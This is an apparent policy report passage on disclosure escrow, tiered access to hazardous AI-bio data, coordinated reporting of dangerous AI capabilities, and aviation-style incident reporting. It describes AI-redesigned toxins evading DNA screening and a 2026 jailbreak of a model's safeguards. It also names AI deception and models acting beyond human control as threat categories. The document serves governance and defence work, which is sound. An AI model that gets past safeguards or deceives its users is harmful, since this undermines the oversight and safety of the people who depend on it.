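An AI review body could write a fairly clear rule for case C, such as requiring review whenever a model breaks into a well-defended test network without human help. A rule for case B would be harder to write. The body could set a threshold for how much a method reduces the cost of training, but it would have little basis for deciding whether a saving of 50% or 90% was dangerous.

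## Disclosure escrow and controlled access

In disclosure escrow, researchers deposit their work with a third party that releases it only on stated conditions, such as a date, an event or a vetted request. In 2012, the US biosecurity board had no such custodian for the details it wanted left out of two influenza papers.

An escrow can do three different jobs:

- prove that an author had a result by a certain date, without publishing it
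- release the result when a date arrives or an event happens
- give the result to vetted people while keeping it from the public

Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper covers conditional release and vetted access for AI research without using the word "escrow". Navaie's code for AI safety research also covers both and adds a way to check that nobody has altered the files. The closest working example holds sensitive data from a study of AI-designed proteins.

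### Proving priority without publishing

Researchers who keep a result secret may lose the credit for it. To help with this, the French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes since the eighteenth century, recording the date and storing them unopened. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent it a manuscript on random processes. He died that June, and the Academy didn't open the envelope until 2000. The deposit proved how much he had understood, but other mathematicians had long since worked out much of the same theory.

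A cryptographic commitment can establish a date without an academy. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. The author would proceed as follows:

1. The author finishes the manuscript, m, and generates a long random number, r.
2. The author combines the two and computes the fingerprint c = H(r, m), where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256.
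3. The author publishes c somewhere that records the date, such as a newspaper or a public archive, and keeps m and r secret.
4. When there is no more need for secrecy, the author publishes m and r.
5. Anyone can now compute the fingerprint again. If it matches c, exactly this manuscript existed by the date on which c appeared.

To cheat, an author would need two manuscripts with the same fingerprint. For a 256-bit fingerprint like SHA-256's, a general search for such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any existing computer. Without the random number, a rival who suspected the file contained one of a thousand short statements could compute all thousand fingerprints and see which one matched.

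A match doesn't prove that the result is correct or that the author didn't copy it. It also doesn't prove that the author was first, because a rival could have had the result earlier without publishing a fingerprint. An author could commit to ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A public register of every fingerprint under the author's name would make that trick easier to spot.

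The fingerprint doesn't contain the manuscript, so if the author loses the file, nobody can recover it. It also gives defenders no information they can use. A custodian could solve both problems by storing the file as well as publishing the fingerprint.

Navaie proposes that authors publish fingerprints of the main files behind a safety study, so that others can detect undisclosed changes. Authors could also publish fingerprints of files that a committee has withheld. When those files were released, readers could check that the authors hadn't quietly corrected them.

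### Releasing on a condition

An escrow can stop authors from keeping material secret for longer than they promised. A custodian with clear instructions can release the deposited files even if the author's employer has since found a commercial reason to withhold them. The escrow can't prevent authors from publishing, because they still know what they deposited.

Navaie's scale of disclosure has four levels.

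| Level | What the public gets | What happens to the sensitive part |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation method, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | There is none to withhold |
| L1: public with redactions | The public material, without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and a recorded reason for the redactions | It stays out of the public version |
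| L2: controlled access | A log entry about the restriction | Vetted outsiders receive it so that they can repeat or attack the work |
| L3: delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is secret | The authors release it once the risk has fallen or protections exist |

The purpose of disclosure escrow and controlled access is to publish the evidence for a claim without publishing the capability. Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison is less helpful when the evidence is itself hazardous. For example, the best proof that a DNA screen fails is a list of dangerous sequences that got through it.

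A single project may also need several levels at once. In case A, the university group could publish a redacted paper, give the sequences to vetted researchers and promise to release everything later. But the scale doesn't specify who should hold the files, so if the group keeps them, the later release depends on its goodwill.

The wording of the release condition determines how much judgement the custodian needs. Deciding whether "the risk has fallen" would require a panel of experts, whereas a clerk could check whether six named companies have confirmed in writing that they have installed the patch. Under the second condition, however, one slow company could block publication indefinitely. It would be sensible to add a final date, after which the custodian releases the paper unless an independent reviewer finds a specific reason to wait.

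One option that Ovadya and Whittlestone list is to release an escrowed paper once another group publishes the same technique. The first team then doesn't have to guard a secret that is already out, but the least cautious team sets the release date for everyone. If that team published only a rough outline, an automatic release would supply the missing details. The custodian should therefore compare the two versions and release only what the other team has already made public.

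A release condition can also depend on other depositors. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, discusses people who want to report harassment but don't want to be the only accuser. Such a person could lodge a complaint with an intermediary, who would pass it on only if someone else complained about the same person. A custodian could likewise put two AI teams in touch once both had deposited the same hazardous method, and a clearinghouse could do the same with submitted papers. Comparing fingerprints wouldn't be enough to find these matches, because two descriptions of the same method would have unrelated fingerprints. Staff would have to read and understand the manuscripts.

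### The protein study and its custodian

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin, changing the protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, and so perhaps its toxicity. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) reports that two DNA-synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of these variants against their screening systems, which failed to detect them. This is very close to case A, except that the discoverers worked for a large company whose chief scientist could contact the synthesis companies' leaders directly.

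The team kept the problem confidential while it worked on a fix. One member, Jacob Beal, asked whom they could safely tell. They decided to include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, because that person was already close enough to the problem. They extended the test to 72 proteins, developed patches for the screening software, and told synthesis companies worldwide around July 2024. The resulting paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins.

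Deciding what to publish took far longer than the first patch. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two, and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what the published version should contain. The experts it consulted were split between full disclosure and restraint. When the team submitted a version without the most sensitive details, the journal's reviewers asked for some of them.

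The solution was to deposit the details with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization. Horvitz (2025), in *When AI Meets Biology*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. If the committee approves, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.
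4. IBBIS releases the material the researcher needs.

Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, described three tiers of restricted material on the podcast. The lowest contains the redesigned protein sequences, the next adds whether the screening tools caught each one, and the highest contains the code for the whole process. The team assigned material to these tiers based on how much work it would save someone who could already use the public AI tools, and openly published material that would save very little.

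The final paper therefore contained much more than the December 2024 preprint. According to Alexanian, people who had read other warnings about AI and biology found this research more convincing because it came with data. In this case a custodian made it possible to publish more, which supports Ovadya and Whittlestone's expectation that better release procedures could make research more open.

The committee is meant to approve most requests. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognizable institution behind them or a good explanation for not having one. Anyone the committee refuses gets a list of reasons and can reply. This is a clear improvement on the practice Ovadya and Whittlestone criticized in 2019, when AI researchers often used Google searches to vet strangers who requested their models.

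Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The terms allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and provide for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. The endowment should make IBBIS less dependent on Microsoft than annual payments would, since Microsoft couldn't stop funding it over a decision it disliked.

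IBBIS isn't fully independent of the study, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper. This doesn't obviously make the data less secure, but a critic who wants to check the results has to apply to an organization that helped produce them. If the application is refused, the critic's reply goes to the same organization, so an appeal to an outside body would be fairer.

There is little evidence yet on how the scheme performs. Horvitz's article and the podcast date from its launch in October 2025, which was too early to have data on how many people apply, how many the committee turns away or how long its reviews take. Horvitz believed *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information. Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers.

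Some defenders could use withheld material without seeing it. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, compares a customer's order with its database of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that this keeps the customer's design private and stops anyone from extracting a list of dangerous sequences from the database. A custodian might be able to add withheld sequences to such a database instead of sending a copy to every company. Researchers studying why a screen had failed would still need to read the withheld sequences.

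### Case A: what the patch does and doesn't end

Escrow suits case A because the secrecy will probably end once there is a patch, but experience with IBBIS suggests that it ends sooner for the paper than for the data.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether someone could get past the patched software by ordering DNA in short pieces and joining them later. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins, most of them redesigned, into about 700,000 overlapping fragments between 25 and 200 letters long. Two of the four screening tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes. Upgraded versions of the other two did better than their earlier versions.

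Detection became much worse when a redesigned fragment differed greatly from the original, and one tool flagged almost nothing below about 30% similarity. Current AI tools seem largely unable to design working proteins that different from the original. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins was also reassuring. But if the design tools improve enough, screens that look for similar sequences will stop working.

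The data from this second study are also available only through IBBIS, even though the companies had patched their tools. That seems reasonable, because the files show which fragments each tool missed and would help an attacker look for the remaining gaps. In case A, it would therefore make sense to release the paper once the companies have installed the patch, but not to release all the data at that point.

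The university group could publish a fingerprint on the day it confirmed the result and deposit the full files with a custodian. The paper would come out once the named companies had installed the patch, or after six months at the latest. The sequences would stay under controlled access. The custodian would regularly run them through the latest screening software and could release those that every major tool caught. Keeping these sequences secret because some companies don't screen orders would be pointless, since an attacker could buy the original toxin's DNA from those companies anyway.

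James Diggans of Twist Bioscience suggested on the Microsoft Research podcast that researchers repeat the original study every six months because AI tools change so quickly. The same schedule would suit the custodian. Repeating the study would show when a new design tool had made an old patch inadequate, although by then the custodian could no longer withdraw anything it had released.

Depositing a file doesn't warn the companies. Microsoft warned them itself. For groups without Microsoft's contacts, Alexanian wants IBBIS to help build a system that AI developers can use before a paper comes out to alert the people who need to respond.

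### Restricting pathogen data before anyone trains on it

The IBBIS arrangement began with a particular discovery. "Biological data governance in an age of AI", a proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, would instead control a whole class of data in advance. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the proposal's five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4.

Newsmax reported that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. They would leave most biological data open and have governments limit access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data". They are concerned about AI models that learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Some developers already leave virus data out of training, but anyone who downloads such a model can train it further on public virus data. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one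 of the paper's authors, said that legitimate researchers should have the data but that nobody should be able to download it anonymously.

The proposal borrows from medical privacy, where researchers already apply for access to sensitive records. NIH has common standards for its controlled-access repositories, covering the application process, the terms of use, the security users must maintain and what the repositories must tell the public. This shows that scientists will accept such controls and that the controls can work on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that they would keep out a determined attacker, who might have a genuine university post.

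The restriction would apply to new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Its value therefore depends on how much the new data would add to a model's abilities. Pannu said there was no expert-backed framework for identifying dangerous datasets, and the five levels are presumably meant to provide one. The researchers also want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly, which would matter a great deal if the first classification were too broad.

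Controlled access can easily favour rich institutions. Under the proposal, governments should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions and countries. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) likewise recommends that access depend on a tool's risk and be fair as well as secure. The framework, written for the non-profit NTI, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts and covers the AI tools themselves. According to NTI, controlling access to a tool also makes it harder for users to avoid or remove the tool's other safeguards.

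### Case B: a condition that may never arrive

A release condition for the cheaper training method is hard to write because there is no patch to wait for. If the team chose "when adequate safeguards exist", the custodian might hold the paper for ever, or until people stopped caring about it. A fixed date would at least end the secrecy, but the team would have little basis for choosing six months over two years.

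Meanwhile, other teams may find the method themselves. Suppose n teams are working on the problem and each finds the method at an average rate of λ per year, independently of the others. The probability that none of them has found it after t years is

e^(−nλt).

If five such teams would each need five years on average (λ = 0.2), the chance that the first team is still alone is 61% after six months and 14% after two years. With 20 teams, it is 14% after six months. These numbers are illustrative, but cheaper training is such a common goal that 20 may well be too low.

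The public notice that Navaie's delayed-release level requires would probably shorten the time further. Unlike a bare fingerprint, an announcement that somebody had cut the cost of training by 90% would show every rival that this was possible, and Bostrom warned that knowing this can be enough to make others try.

Controlled access is also less suitable here than in case A. A vetted biologist can study thousands of protein sequences and then delete them, but a training method may be a single idea. Engineers who read it would still remember it when they went back to work on their own models, even if they kept their promise not to share it.

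The most useful part of escrow in case B is therefore the fingerprint. A team that had published one could spend a month or two asking a review panel for advice, with less fear of losing its claim to be first if a rival published a paper. Conferences and employers might still reasonably give more credit to the rival, whose paper people could read. If the panel found no defence that needed time to prepare, the team could publish its paper with the random number, and anyone could then verify the earlier date.

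## A coordinator for reports of dangerous AI capabilities

Panels, clearinghouses and escrows all handle written research. In case C, a company has found that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, but it may not have written anything up. A reporting channel gives the finder one place to report such a capability, and a coordinator there passes the report to people who can prepare for it.

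The most detailed design is Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed in June 2024 after interviews with 66 experts. IAPS designed it for the US government and prefers compulsory reporting, which would require new law, but offers a voluntary version as a fallback.

### The model from computer security

CDDC borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the computer-security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes the program. If many products share the flaw, or the researcher doesn't know whom to tell, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can find the right people. The company writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the finding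 once users have had time to install the patch.

AI companies have tried something similar among themselves. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes an early pilot in which laboratories would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them.

The procedure works because a software flaw normally has an owner and a patch, but a dangerous capability may have neither. The company in case C owns its model and can withhold it, but it doesn't own the networks the model can break into, and it can't stop a rival from training a model with the same ability. The nearest thing to a patch is for thousands of other organizations to strengthen their defences. A capability can also be worth keeping, since a model that finds security holes can help people close them.

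CDDC can therefore only give defenders more time, because it works only while attackers either don't know about the capability or lack a system with it. If securing the networks took two years on average and a rival needed one year on average to build a similar model, Commey's formula for a defender's head start implies that the defenders would finish first only a third of the time, however long the company kept quiet.

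The software procedure fits even ordinary flaws in AI models imperfectly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own process, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a coordination centre because one flaw can affect many systems and suppliers. The procedure fits better for a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, because the developer owns the safeguards and can improve them. But a jailbreak matters mostly because of the capability it gives access to, so a single report to a coordinator would often describe both.

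### Finders, coordinator and defenders

The coordinator connects finders, who first notice a dangerous capability, with defenders, who can respond to it. Finders may work for the developer, an outside testing organization or a government institute, or they may be independent researchers. Defenders include government agencies, other AI companies, the cloud companies that supply computing power, and specialists such as DNA-synthesis companies.

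Under the preferred version, Congress would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous capabilities by a deadline, with penalties for inaccurate or missing reports. Employees and contractors could report directly to the coordinator and would be legally protected from retaliation. Independent researchers would normally tell both the developer and the coordinator.

Without such a law, anyone could still report through an online form. The coordinator could also sign agreements with individual companies, which would provide full documentation in return for a promise to keep their reports confidential and use them only for stated purposes. The government would need to clarify that sharing this information does not break competition law, as it did in 2014 for information about computer-security threats.

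A report would contain:

- the name of the developer or tester, and an identifier for the model
- a marking that shows how sensitive the information is
- the tests for dangerous capabilities, who ran them and what they found
- the protections in place or planned, including plans for responding to an incident
- the amount and type of computing power used in training, and who supplied it

A report to the coordinator would leave out the model's design, its training data and the techniques used to train it, because competitors or thieves could exploit them. This almost rules out reporting the hazard in case B, which is a training technique. The coordinator might notice that a very capable model had been trained with surprisingly little computing power, but it would not learn how. Knowing that this was possible would be a useful warning, but the warning would come only if the team had trained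 a model powerful enough to report.

### Sorting the reports

The proposal would adapt a scheme that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. The scheme chooses one of four responses to each flaw (Track, Track\*, Attend or Act) based on facts such as its likely effect on the public and how easily someone could exploit it, rather than giving it a severity score. This suits a coordinator, which has to decide what to do next. The categories would still need definitions, since one person might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths, and another only if it could cause a thousand.

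The coordinator would then send the report to the working group for that kind of threat. The six groups would cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and manipulation, and models that act beyond human control. Each would have a lead agency, such as the health department for biology and CISA for cyberattacks. No existing agency is responsible for uncontrolled models, so the coordinator's own staff would handle those. The most severe threats would go to the President and the National Security Council.

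IAPS estimated that 15 staff and an annual budget of about $8 million would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. Most would come from 5 to 10 companies that test their models roughly every three months. Even if each company reported on all six kinds of threat every time, they would send only 120 to 240 reports a year. The upper estimate leaves room for independent researchers, whose reports could be numerous and less reliable. Known testers could have an electronic signature that moved their reports to the front of the queue.

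Some of the experts IAPS interviewed warned that a reporting system designed to catch sudden jumps in capability could miss a danger that built up gradually. They thought the government would eventually need to track small improvements too. That would take more staff than the first budget allows.

### The four gaps

IAPS designed the system around four gaps.

The evaluation gap is the lack of reliable tests for dangerous capabilities and of agreement about which capabilities are dangerous. A test written for one company's model may not work on another's. CDDC would fund more government testing but otherwise depends on the science improving. That is a large assumption, because a coordinator can only sort reports of capabilities that someone has been able to measure.

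The reporting gap exists because companies and testers have good reasons to stay silent. Companies fear leaks, damage to their reputations and attention from regulators. A tester may break the law by confirming a finding, for instance by making a controlled substance to check that a model's instructions work.

No US office had the job of collecting these reports and passing them on. Companies did not do this themselves, partly because they were unsure whether sharing test results would break competition law.

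The defence gap is that nobody is clearly responsible for defending against some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive their users. A coordinator would have nobody to send reports about those risks to.

### Who would host it

IAPS wanted a coordinator with technical expertise, good relations with companies and agencies, independence from both, and very strong security. It found no obvious institution to host one.

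| Possible host | The case for it |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | It already received some companies' reports, and it knows the AI chip trade from administering export controls |
| US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | It had specialists in AI safety and was not a regulator, so companies might be more open with it |
| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | It already shares information on cyber threats with companies and other agencies, and its working groups could meet in private |
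| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | It had access to classified testing facilities and links to nuclear security |
| A non-governmental body like the CERT Coordination Center | It would need no new law and could probably hire faster |

A related policy memo, IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the coordinator. BIS had the most direct experience, but companies would then be reporting their most dangerous capabilities to an agency that can restrict their exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, used export controls against an AI company, making BIS look like a worse choice than it did in 2024.

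US senators had suggested an information sharing and analysis center for AI in 2024. Such centers are usually private and let companies in one industry warn each other about threats. IAPS preferred a government office because of the security needed. It also wanted a narrower focus, because a center for all "AI risks" might receive so many reports that it would be slow to spot the dangerous ones. However, companies might be more willing to share information with a body they ran themselves.

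### Case C, from discovery to response

One of the scenarios in the proposal is nearly identical to case C:

1. Partway through training a model, a company finds that it has become much better at discovering and exploiting weaknesses in the computers that run critical infrastructure.
2. The company reports this to the coordinator, which forwards the report to CISA.
3. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. The company tightens its security and restricts the model's use.
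4. Federal agencies and the company use the model to find weaknesses in several sectors so that the operators can fix them. The government requires AI developers to protect their models better against theft.
5. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The scheme addresses the problem in case C of how to warn some people without telling everyone. The coordinator could ask other developers to test models of a similar size without revealing which company prompted the request.

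The ending is optimistic because it depends on CISA being able to repeat the test, the hostile state taking a full year, and operators fixing what the model finds. Small utilities with old equipment might not make the repairs in time. A list of every weakness the model found would be very useful to an attacker until the repairs were finished.

Part of the scenario has since happened without a coordinator. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic first limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find security flaws, to a small group of companies and research partners under Project Glasswing. This gave those defenders a head start, but Anthropic chose who received access. Aspen Digital argues that such early access should follow public rules, including on who is eligible, much as many companies now publish their policies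 on reporting software flaws.

The proposal also describes a similar scenario in which academics discover that an AI design tool can get dangerous sequences past DNA screening. The health or defence department confirms the finding in a laboratory, then works with synthesis companies on better screens.

### What happened to the institutions

CDDC was meant to build on President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report some test results to BIS. IAPS already considered the order a weak foundation, because it relied on a legal power that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. It still evaluates models and exchanges information with companies that volunteer it.

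In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told agencies to partner with AI companies to share threat intelligence and test models. A week later, the government was in a public dispute with one of those companies.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two models from the same powerful family, Mythos 5 for the members of Project Glasswing and Fable 5 for the public. Fable differed in having safeguards that passed requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model.

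Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reportedly got around some of the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the government's response to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He raised the problem with the White House on 11 June, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a report that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion.

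The two sides describe the next 24 hours differently. A senior White House official said export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security.

On the evening of 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

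Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company believed the evidence was a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It said nobody had found a general way to defeat its safeguards, but did not claim they were perfect.

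Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, although the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned the suspicion.

The government allowed some trusted US organizations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for future releases. The dispute produced a reporting arrangement, but apparently only for one company. It also raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to an AI model, as Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

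A coordinator could have helped establish the facts. Amazon would have had an office to report to, and government testers could have checked, perhaps in only a few days, whether other public models found the same flaws. But somebody would still have had to decide whether Fable should stay available in the meantime, and CDDC gives the coordinator no power to suspend a model. The two sides also disagreed about how much a narrow jailbreak matters. IAPS had noticed in 2024 that testers and companies had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding is, but its proposal doesn't provide one.

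### Hersman's fusion center

A month after the order, Rebecca Hersman of the research organization GovAI, who once led the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a permanent body to prevent a repeat. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) called the June events a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. She expects the next crisis to involve biology, where much of what the government knows about possible attackers is classified, so AI companies can't see it.

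Her AI Threat Fusion Center would bring together AI companies, intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies would share what they learn about dangerous capabilities and suspicious users, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The government would share intelligence on who is seeking weapons and how. The center would combine this information, run classified tests on models and warn its members in a crisis. It would also assess the hazards of releasing dual-use data, so it would resemble a review panel more than CDDC does.

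Few people at AI companies could read the classified material, because security clearances are slow to get and limited to US citizens, and many of the companies' researchers are foreign. Hersman would rely on a small core of cleared experts, give others one-time briefings on particular matters when necessary, and give everyone else versions with the most sensitive parts removed. The center would also need its own secure offices and computers.

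| | CDDC (2024) | AI Threat Fusion Center (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Mainly from finders to defenders | Both ways, including intelligence for companies |
| Who can report | Developers, testers, independent researchers and whistleblowers | Mainly AI companies and government agencies |
| Who runs it | A government office, or failing that a non-governmental one | Government and companies share the governance |
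| Why companies would report | Preferably because the law required it | Access to intelligence, and protection from some legal risks |
| First priority | The most advanced models, across six kinds of threat | Biological threats, then others |

Without the legal protection, a company that passes on a finding about weapons may expose itself to civil or even criminal penalties under export-control law, so the safest course is to say nothing. Hersman would also stop the government from using what companies shared to punish them, which companies would probably insist on after June.

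The government would find this promise hard to keep. If Amazon had taken its finding to the center, the Commerce Department might have been unable to base an order on it, even though officials suspected that a foreign group was already exploiting the jailbreak. A workable rule would probably need an exception for emergencies, and companies would want to know who could declare one.

The center would have been most useful in June for sharing evidence. If officials had a classified reason for their alarm, a few people at Anthropic with security clearances could have examined the evidence instead of hearing a verbal summary. The two sides might still have disagreed, as the biosecurity board's members did about the influenza virus after reading the same paper.

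The fusion center would be a worse fit than CDDC for the university group in case A. The group might include foreign students and would have no members with security clearances, and the proposal gives outside researchers no clear way to submit a finding. The group could receive advice to delay its paper but no explanation that its members were allowed to read.

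## Reporting channels for flaws, incidents and near-misses

Reporting channels usually deal with events that have already happened, whereas review bodies judge research before its release. These events include accidents, discoveries of flaws, and near-misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. The coordinator proposed in 2024 would mainly pass on urgent warnings about particular AI capabilities. A channel can also collect reports from many organizations over the years and look for recurring mistakes.

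Aviation has had a reporting channel for incidents and near-misses for 50 years. Six AI companies have shared information privately since 2025, but outsiders know little about the results.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. US accident investigators then learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

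The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by starting a voluntary reporting programme. It expected people to report more freely if the reports went to somebody other than the regulator, so it asked the space agency NASA to run the system and agreed to fund it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

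1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or hazard on a form, with their name and contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
3. If the report describes a current hazard, the analysts send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
4. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
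5. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023, it passed on a concern about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X".

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It received 106,087 in 2023 and has now received over 2.3 million in total. NASA says it generally gets more than 10,000 a month now, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Very few reports lead to an alert; NASA issued 36 that month, or one for every 246 reports it received. The rest can still reveal a common problem, and NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight.

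The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many flights. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

### Why pilots trust it

Pilots have good reason to believe that NASA will protect their names. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) reports no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and its regulations prevent it from using them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities with names attached.

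Reporting can also spare a pilot a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was accidental
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
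- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days

Some people probably report mainly to protect themselves, but their reports can still warn others.

AI researchers would be harder to protect in the same way. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a description of an unusual capability might be enough to identify one of them. The FAA can also offer leniency because it has penalties to waive. An engineer at an AI company may worry more about losing their job, and a regulator's leniency wouldn't prevent that. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to rely more on confidentiality, even though it would be harder to provide.

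The aviation system also takes reports from individuals, so an airline can't stop its pilots from using it. The main AI reporting systems rely on reports from companies.

### Kolt and colleagues' plan for developers

The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up, had collected more than 2,000 reports of harm by 2024. It covered only harm from AI systems already in use, so it left out near-misses and dangers that developers found in testing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models report these too.

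Under one proposal, only government agencies would learn how a company had trained a model. Other developers and selected outside experts would receive test results, accounts of incidents and near-misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of the company's safeguards. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own.

This reciprocity rule gives companies a reason to join, but some people who most need a warning have nothing to share in return. In case A, the DNA-synthesis companies don't develop frontier models, so they would have to hear about the gap from a government agency or an outside expert.

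Reports to competitors could leave out the company's name, while reports to the government would normally include it. Kolt and colleagues concede that competitors might still guess which company it was from the tests it had run. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. This would help ease the fear that a company could expose its own problems while its rivals kept quiet.

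The plan could be voluntary or part of a law. A law could protect companies from liability for what they reported and penalize false reports. But Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results might discourage companies from testing thoroughly. Aviation has less of this problem because a near-collision happens whether or not anyone is looking for it, while a model's dangerous capability may stay unknown until somebody tests for it.

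They leave open whether companies should report a fixed number of days before or after release, or when a model reaches a certain capability level. For case C, the capability level would be the better trigger, because the company might never release the model.

### Flaws that outsiders find

People outside AI companies also find flaws in AI models. In 2023, several leading developers promised the US government that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. But researchers still have to work out whom to contact at each company, what to include in a report and whether the company might take legal action.

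In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a disclosure coordination centre to pass each report to every company the flaw affects. A standard form would make duplicate reports easier to recognize. Researchers need legal protection because trying to get past a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use.

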